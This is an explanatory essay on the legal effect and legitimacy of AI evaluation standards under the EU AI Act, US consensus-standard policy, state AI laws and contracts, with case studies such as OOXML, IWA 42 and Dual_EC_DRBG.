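Codes of practice are more important for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office helps providers and independent experts draw them up under Article 56 of the AI Act. The first code took just over nine months to draft and appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains in its recitals that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. For that reason it removed the Commission's power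 to approve them by implementing act, but providers can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

| Document | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption for the requirements it covers |
| Harmonised standard not yet cited | No presumption |
| Common specification | Presumption for the requirements it covers |
| Code of practice assessed as adequate | Provider may rely on it, without a presumption |
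| TS, PAS or workshop agreement | No presumption, but possible evidence |
| TR | No presumption, but useful background |

The code resembles a fast-track document in that no national standards body votes on it. It took about a fifth as long to produce as ISO and IEC's TS 42119-2, and its status in EU law is clearer.

### "Standardised protocols" for frontier models

Article 55 may still give a TS some legal relevance. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not define a standardised protocol or limit the phrase to harmonised standards, so a provider could plausibly argue that a TS qualifies.

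The rest of the phrase could defeat that argument. A TS that named SWE-bench Verified would have been a standardised protocol in March 2026, but OpenAI had just explained why the benchmark no longer measured frontier coding ability. An old TS about reporting would be easier to defend.

Providers of these models have no harmonised standard to use instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes standards in development for high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies also covers requirements for high-risk systems. A developer that tests whether its model could break into a company's network therefore cannot obtain a presumption of conformity for that test.

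### How late the European standards are

The standards were due by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026. A presentation on the website of the Council of the European Union lists several reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. The last reason suggests that widening participation could slow the work.

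EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The Commission had cited it in the Official Journal by 2 December, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox. The citation therefore came more than a year after the original deadline, and for up to four months EN 18286 was a published European Standard that gave no presumption of conformity.

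Its presumption covers only Article 17, which requires a quality management system, including procedures for testing. A provider could be presumed to organise its tests properly and still have to prove that its system is accurate enough.

### Shortening the full procedure

CEN and CENELEC gave priority to the standards the Commission had requested. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 their technical boards postponed all new AI proposals outside that request. New work could not start until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and JTC 21's working groups had dealt with the resulting comments. The legal demand for full standards therefore delayed the quicker documents too. A proposal for a TS on testing AI agents, for example, would have had to wait even if companies urgently wanted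 one.

The boards agreed further measures at their meeting of 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

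A European Standard could already skip the formal vote if the committee accepted no technical changes. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard with technical comments still unanswered. Suppose a national body notices during the enquiry that an image recognition system could pass a robustness test without being tested on blurred photographs. Normally, the committee could correct the test before the formal vote. Under the new measures, providers might use the faulty test until the next version, and they would have a presumption of conformity if the Commission had cited the standard. The Commission should assess the text before citing it and may catch the fault, but it would need people who understood the test as well as the committee did.

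The decision drew objections immediately. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) described it as a departure from the usual consensus-based process and reported that several key people involved opposed it. The law firm CMS framed the choice as *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that all national members and stakeholders could still take part in the enquiry.

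That reply is more convincing about the missing vote than about the drafting group, because national members would still have one chance to reject a text. But a small group would make many choices while finishing a draft, and other experts may not have time to reopen them, especially if they see the text only for final comments. Doubts about who writes these standards had already been raised. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21.

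It is too early to tell how much time the measures save. The catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) shows that a formal vote ended on 11 June 2026, so the first standard apparently did not use the shortcut. A later standard that used it would need only one 12-week vote, the same as a CEN TS. JTC 21 would then have little reason to choose a TS for a subject in the Commission's request.

### The Omnibus and the new dates

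EU lawmakers also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In its recitals, the Omnibus attributes the change to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

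People who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection from badly tested systems, partly because the committees were late. A comparison of publication dates would miss this harm from slow standardisation. However, applying the duties on time would have left thousands of providers to interpret them on their own.

The duties will apply on the new dates even if the remaining standards are late again, and providers would then have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension.

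The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Evaluation methods are changing fastest for these models, which have no harmonised standards, so the code and any useful TS or guidance matter more here than for high-risk systems.

### The American preference for consensus standards

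Under US law, how a document was developed matters more than what type of document it is. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies, unless doing so would be impractical or illegal. An agency that uses a government standard instead must explain why. *Circular A-119*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out how agencies should apply this policy. Under the circular, a consensus body should be open, balance different interests, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus, which need not mean unanimity.

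A TS from SC 42 would probably qualify, because the ISO and IEC procedures include all these features and the policy does not require a worldwide vote. An agency might hesitate over a PAS that passed by 12 votes to 10. An IWA has open registration and appeals, but the organisers only have to seek a balance of interests, so whether it qualified would depend largely on who attended.

NIST guidance does not count as a consensus standard by itself, because NIST staff decide what to publish, even when NIST asks for comments, as it does on documents such as AI 800-2. This gives NIST another reason to send its zero drafts to SC 42, since a text that ISO and IEC later publish could count as a consensus standard. Agencies can still use NIST guidance in the meantime. The Act does not forbid it, and many kinds of AI testing have no suitable consensus standard to use instead.

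None of this binds private developers. The policy governs which documents agencies choose when they write rules or buy products. A company that follows a TS gains no presumption that its model is lawful.

### Standards in state AI laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

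The law does not name any standards or require developers to adopt a particular one. A developer could reasonably treat an ISO/IEC TS as an international standard, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice as industry best practice. AI 800-2 is harder to classify, because it comes from a national agency but is neither a consensus standard nor an industry document. A developer can still mention it in the framework.

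A specific promise in a developer's framework can become enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a framework states that every evaluation report will conform to a certain TS, the developer could break the law by producing an incomplete report, even though the TS is voluntary. This may encourage developers to make vague commitments, such as "We take account of relevant international standards", which are much harder to violate. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

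New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's approach and also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

Texas goes further by recognising a named document. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a new vote in the legislature. This keeps the reference current but gives the staff of a federal agency some influence over state law.

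### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A contract can make any of these documents binding on those who sign it. The best-documented example is NIST's *SP 800-171*, published in 2015, which advises organisations on protecting sensitive government information. The US Department of Defense then put it into a standard contract clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement it. A defence contractor that ignored it could be in breach of contract, though it remained guidance for everybody else.

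In March 2025, the Department of Justice announced that the contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had given itself a score of 104 out of 110 for implementing *SP 800-171*. A consultant later put the score at −142, but the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it sold a model to the government and falsely said that the evaluation report conformed to a TS.

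Contracts can also keep an old text in use. When NIST issued the third revision of *SP 800-171* in May 2024, the Defense Department told its contractors to keep using the second, which gave them time to adapt. A similar decision about a document on testing frontier models might leave suppliers using obsolete methods long after the publisher had replaced them.

European public buyers can also refer to fast-track documents. EU procurement law lets them cite specifications from the European standards bodies, as long as they accept equivalent solutions. The EU's standardisation regulation also allows the Commission to approve some specifications from other organisations for use in procurement. These must have market acceptance and must not conflict with European Standards. The provision is mainly for specifications that help computer systems work together, so it might suit a common file format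 for test results better than a method for testing dangerous capabilities.

**Audits** can give a voluntary document similar force. If a bank's contract requires an annual audit of its AI supplier against a TS, the auditor will check each requirement, and the supplier may lose the contract for failing one it had thought unimportant.

**Courts** may consider voluntary documents when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that omitted a precaution recommended in a widely used TS would probably have to explain why. Following the TS would help its defence but would not guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The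 same reasoning could apply to a developer that relied on an old testing method after its faults had become well known.

Some legislatures have made the legal effect of these documents more predictable. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When the framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version. A similar rule for AI evaluation would fit yearly profiles well, though the field changes a lot in a year.

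### One report in Brussels, Sacramento and a contract

Suppose ISO and IEC publish the reporting protocol from earlier sections as a TS. A large developer tests whether its new model can break into simulated company networks, and the model succeeds in 10 of 40 runs. The developer's report conforms fully to the TS. It gives the model version, the harness, the number of runs and the interval of about 12% to 38%, and it states that the safeguards were off.

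In Brussels, the developer could include the report in the technical documentation the AI Act requires and cite the TS as a standardised protocol under Article 55. The Commission would not have to presume compliance. It could ask whether the networks were realistic, whether a better harness would have raised the success rate, and what the developer did about a model that succeeded a quarter of the time. If the developer had signed the code of practice, it would also have to meet the code's commitments on assessing and reducing risk, which a TS on reporting would not cover.

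In California, the report would help show that the developer had kept its promise to follow the TS. SB 53 sets no maximum success rate for such a test, so the result would not by itself put the developer in breach. But if the next report left out the number of runs, the attorney general could argue that the developer had broken its own framework. A competitor that had never mentioned the TS could leave out the number of runs without that risk.

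A hospital group that buys the model could get more from the TS if its contract requires reports that conform to the 2027 edition. The hospital group could then demand a correction if anything is missing from a report. Supplying a conforming report would be enough to meet this requirement, so the contract would need a separate clause on how well the model must perform. It should also specify what happens when a new edition comes out. Otherwise the developer could keep supplying reports under the 2027 rules for as long as the contract lasts.

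## What legitimacy is given up, and do full standards have it?

Contracts and laws can make a document affect people who had no part in writing it. If a hospital group chooses a model because its evaluation report conforms to a TS, the patients depend on choices that a few dozen experts made. Those choices are legitimate if the patients have good reason to accept them. Votes and comment periods are meant to provide that legitimacy, and fast-track documents give up some of them. It is less clear how much legitimacy they give a full standard in practice.

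### Three sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people might accept a decision. They may have had a say in it (input legitimacy), or it may solve their problems (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from deciding openly and fairly. For a standard, these correspond to who takes part, how well the standard works, and how open and fair the process is.

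A document can have one of these without the others. For example, six AI developers could write an excellent reporting protocol in private, while a committee from forty countries could hear every objection and still publish one too vague to use.

Good results make up for a weak process more easily when users can judge the results themselves. If a workshop agrees on a file format for test scores, laboratories soon find out whether their programs can read each other's files. A decision about how high a score makes a model too dangerous to release is harder to check, and people who would profit from the release may want a different cutoff from people who would bear the harm.

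*Standardised bias?*, an article on the EU's AI Act, describes a similar dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. They can settle questions of value themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or they can seek consensus among people with opposed interests. Consensus may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that international standards create winners and losers even when the discussion is technical. They say companies do best when they learn of a proposal early and can speak through a well-organised national system. A short timetable should make early knowledge more valuable, because latecomers have less time to catch up.

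### The World Trade Organization's six principles

In 2000, a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for developing international standards. ISO/IEC use them to judge whether a standard is international, and the 2026 rulebook is meant to safeguard them in other documents too. The principles affect trade because governments must use international standards as a basis for regulation, though they have some freedom to choose which ones (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013, *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*).

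The table applies the principles to three ISO and IEC documents and to NIST guidance such as AI 800-2.

| Principle | TS | PAS | IWA | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: accessible information and time to comment | Partly: national bodies see drafts, but there is no worldwide enquiry | Partly: as for a TS, though an outside text is already public | Partly: public notice, but drafts go to registered participants | Largely: public drafts and comment periods, but few replies |
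| Openness: all countries can take part | Largely: national bodies can join the committee | Largely: as for a TS | Largely: anyone can register if there is room | Partly: anyone can comment, but NIST decides |
| Impartiality and consensus: no favoured company or country | Largely: two-thirds majority | Weakly: simple majority | Depends on who attends | Weakly: one government decides |
| Effectiveness and relevance: meets needs and keeps up with science | Depends on how often the committee revises it | Expiry forces a decision within six years | Expiry forces a decision within six years | Quick to change, but no duty to do so |
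| Coherence: no conflict or duplication | Partly: rivals allowed | Partly: rivals allowed | Partly: rivals allowed | Weakly: no duty to avoid overlap |
| Development: poorer countries can take part effectively | Weakly: only P-members vote | Weakly: only P-members vote | Partly: no nomination needed, but fees and travel may deter people | Weakly: free to read, but no vote |

The principle of transparency calls for "adequate time and opportunities" for written comments, in the wording that SAC/TC 265's *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* reproduces in English and Chinese. NIST does better on transparency than an ISO committee because anyone can download its draft. It does much worse on impartiality because its staff choose the final text and it has a stated aim of promoting US interests.

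The PAS is weakest where the vote is close, because a bare majority of countries is hardly general agreement.

A full standard has a clear advantage on the last principle. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) counts 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts in SC 42's parent committee. The WTO has 166 members, so more than 100 of them have no national body on that committee. Their standards bodies may still be able to vote on a full standard at the enquiry stage, but they have no vote on a TS or a PAS.

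### The case against speed

That vote matters most to countries that can't afford to follow a committee for years, because a national body with a small staff can still read one finished draft and object to it. Suppose a country with little AI industry imports models for its health service, and a draft TS allows developers to test them in English alone. Unless the country is a P-member, its national body cannot vote against the draft.

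Civil society groups have a similar problem with time. An expert from a non-profit organisation told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents of JTC 21, the European AI committee. The international network of AI institutes produced its best practice document in about seven months. A document produced that quickly might appear before a group could learn the procedure and find money for an expert.

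Those who do join in time may find that the proposer of a CWA or the sponsor of a BSI PAS has already set the scope. A consumer group could then persuade the others to change how failed runs are reported but still be unable to add a test for discrimination.

Appeals are also weaker on some routes. The ISO/IEC rulebook allows appeals against the decisions of a subcommittee, a technical committee and the technical management board, so a country that objects to how SC 42 handled a TS can go to a higher level. Someone who objects to an IWA has eight weeks to appeal to the technical management board. NIST has no comparable appeal for its guidance, so a critic can only write to it again or complain to politicians.

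These losses become more serious the more a document affects people who were absent from its drafting. A laboratory can stop using a TS that it has tried and dislikes, but a job applicant rejected by a badly tested system cannot opt out of the TS's effects.

### Who sits on the AI committees

Defenders of quicker documents can reply that full standards don't have broad participation either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to identify the members of JTC 21, mainly by searching LinkedIn, and found 143 people.

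| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from US ones. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

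The study has limits. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it could not confirm every person's membership. Consultants may well advertise their membership online more often than civil servants do, because it helps them find clients, though the group saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertises.

The missing members could also change the result. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the study missed 57 people, and the corporate share could fall to 39% if none of them worked for companies or consultancies, or rise to about 68% if all of them did. The study therefore cannot prove a corporate majority by itself.

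The European Commission acknowledged at the time that industry still made up most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it instead cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

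Both answers could be true. The membership may have changed, and some "independents" may be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted separately. But the results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how the questionnaire defined the groups. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

The national committees matter just as much, because they decide how their countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society made up about 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A national vote can represent a whole country only if its standards body hears from more than the companies that pay to join. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)*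 (2024) reports that 8 of the 14 EU member states that answered its survey had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation.

The number of countries represented at a meeting can also be misleading. A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries express very similar views, then realised they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but a delegation leader can still influence a discussion through emphasis and well-timed questions.

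Civil society and small firms do have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the few independent experts are very active.

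Less is known about SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its study, a Huawei vice president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The latest ISO-wide figures the Observatory could find were from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. Those figures are too old to describe an AI committee in 2026. Still, a TS and a full standard from SC 42 have much the same authors, though more outsiders get a chance to reject the full standard.

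Writing the rules outside the standards bodies doesn't solve the problem either. Model providers had workshops with the chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory later claimed that large technology companies pressured the Commission to weaken the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

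### What years of meetings cost

A long procedure gives outsiders more chances to speak, but taking part costs them more. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described attending meetings and collecting her members' feedback as a full-time job. If one full-time person costs a trade union €80,000 a year, the union would spend about €293,000 on a 44-month project such as TS 42119-2, compared with about €47,000 on a seven-month project. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work.

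The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, but they have no vote on European Standards. According to the Commission, they name long procedures and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. A shorter process might be fairer to them if it gave proper notice and let them read the draft.

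A longer argument can change the outcome, as a dispute over quality management shows. US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing full standard for managing AI within an organisation. That standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under it, a company might have been able to balance harm to people against its own profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act.

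The argument delayed the work by more than a year, but it probably protected the public better than quick adoption would have. However, ISO/IEC 42001 had already passed the full international procedure. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in the European work. The people in JTC 21 found the problem because they had a law to compare the text with, so extra months in SC 42 might not have revealed it.

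Delay can also be a tactic. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to keep the work in ISO and IEC. If so, a long procedure can help the companies it is meant to restrain.

### Closed meetings and paywalls

JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or a list of its members. Anyone who wants them must join a national body and ask to take part. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what in a meeting without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. That may help people speak freely, but it makes it harder for the public to know whose interests prevailed.

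Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients, as it does for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI companies from committees that need their expertise. That is a good argument against banning companies, but not for keeping their names secret. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

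Workshop agreements are more open about authorship than harmonised standards, because they name the organisations behind them. Readers of a harmonised standard usually cannot find out who wrote it, even though it has a much stronger legal effect.

Many people also have to pay to read a standard. In October 2026, the Commission proposed making about 3,650 harmonised standards available free online, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report. The same proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to consider the proposal. A TS is not a harmonised standard, so small laboratories might still have to pay for a TS, while NIST guidance is free.

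A published standard must still work to be legitimate. A full standard that named SWE-bench Verified would have lost much of its authority in 2026, no matter how many countries had voted for it. Outdated rules could also make people who had no say in them pay for tests that provide little information.

### Microsoft's document format

The best-known dispute over accelerated standardisation concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format Microsoft developed for Office. The industry body Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1 under the old fast-track procedure. National bodies had five months to vote on a text of about 6,000 pages. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard.

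OOXML failed both voting tests in September 2007. It passed them in March 2008, after countries had been allowed to change their votes.

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-member votes in favour | At least two-thirds | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In between, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with the comments. Ecma had proposed about 1,000 responses. At seven hours a day, the delegates would have had about two minutes for each response. They voted on most of the responses without discussing them individually, and national bodies then had 30 days to reconsider.

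Problems also arose within countries. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee. Microsoft later called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled its vote because one participant had voted more than once.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, questioning whether members had had enough time to see the final revisions before voting (Mackie, 2008, *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*). In July 2008, the chief executives of ISO and IEC recommended that the two management boards not pursue the appeals, according to a copy of their memo in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008).

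An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the boards' members to go further, and none of the four received it. Under that rule, an appeal could fail even if most board members wanted to hear it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Succeeds* calls the four protests unique in ISO's history. InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) reports that six members questioned ISO's relevance after the decision.

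OOXML had more formal safeguards than any TS has. All national bodies could vote, the first vote stopped the text, and critics could appeal. But the process was weak in practice because delegates had too little time to examine the changes properly. A longer Geneva meeting might have done more for the standard's legitimacy than another vote.

The PAS rules require only a simple majority, so with the first vote of 17 to 15, OOXML could have been published as a PAS in September 2007 despite the objections, though it would have had a lower status and an expiry date. The adoption process that replaced the fast-track procedure prevents a repeat of the hurried repair of OOXML, because an outside text that needs immediate changes has to leave the process.

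The format became very common, but mainly because so many people used Microsoft Office. A method's popularity can therefore be poor evidence that it deserved approval. If a leading AI developer offered its own testing protocol to SC 42, many laboratories might already use it only because they tested that developer's models. The committee would still have to ask whether the protocol favoured those models.

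### The net zero workshop

ISO developed IWA 42, its guidelines on net zero emissions, quickly and with unusually broad participation. It published them at the UN climate conference in Egypt in November 2022. Many companies had promised to reach net zero, but some counted only the emissions from their own buildings and vehicles, while others included their suppliers and customers. IWA 42 gave companies common definitions and recommendations on setting targets, using carbon credits and reporting progress.

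IWA 42 was probably more open than most full standards. BSI led the work on it with a UN-backed climate campaign. By ISO's count, more than 1,200 people from over 100 countries took part, which is more than twice the number of national bodies in JTC 1. ISO also made the guidelines free to read.

The process was weaker in other ways. With so many participants, most must have commented on drafts instead of writing them. National bodies did not vote on the text, and a company could register as easily as a campaign group. Broad participation is no evidence that the guidelines made companies' promises more honest.

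ISO announced in June 2024 that it would turn the guidelines into a full standard, ISO 14060, which independent auditors could use to check a company's claims. It planned to publish the standard in November 2025, three years after the IWA. The conversion gives national bodies a vote they did not have in 2022, and they vote before the text includes requirements. That order seems sensible because companies could try out the recommendations early, and countries could vote before anyone had to prove conformity.

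A free online workshop on the reporting protocol for AI evaluations could attract small laboratories, hospitals and civil society groups that would never join SC 42. But few hospitals employ anyone who could say how a harness should handle failed runs, and the organisers would find it harder to recruit participants than IWA 42's did. IWA 42 had the publicity of a UN conference and a subject that thousands of companies already worked on.

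### When only a few people can judge the test

Participation is hardest to widen for tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, a workshop on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs people who understand both biology and language models. Many of them work for developers or governments, and developers control access to unreleased models. The participants also cannot publish the most realistic tasks, because these could help an attacker and let future models learn the answers.

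Inviting more people, the usual remedy, would not help much. A patients' group has a strong interest in preventing a biological attack, but it may be unable to judge whether a question about growing a virus is realistic, and an extra vote for its country would not change that.

An example from cryptography shows why relying on a few experts is still risky. In 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. ISO and IEC also included it in a full standard. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output. NIST advised against using it in 2013, after leaked documents increased suspicions that the NSA had built in a back door. Full international approval did not protect users, but outside researchers could find the weakness because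 the method was public.

They would have no such opportunity with a secret set of biology questions. A government institute might write questions that were too easy, or a developer might persuade the institute to drop questions that the developer's model answered well. Neither problem would be visible in the published score.

A document on these tests could compensate by making the process easier to inspect. It could publish the rules for choosing questions and require reviewers from several countries, with no financial ties to the developer, to examine the questions in private. The institute would report how many questions the reviewers rejected and, in general terms, why. Testers would also have to disclose what access the developer gave them and whether the developer could block publication of the results.

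A small group of specialists could reasonably agree on much of this in a quick workshop. They are less suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept. Setting the score at which a developer must withhold a model would affect the people who would use the model and the people an attack might kill. Expertise in virology gives the specialists no special authority to weigh those interests. A government or legislature could use the workshop's results to set that limit, and change it if the public disagreed.

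Urgency strengthens the case for letting the specialists publish quickly. If a new model can already help an attacker, waiting three years for a worldwide vote also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. But the first group does not have to keep sole control of a quick document. The institute could publish a provisional method, give outside reviewers access within months and invite other countries to challenge the rules before the next edition.
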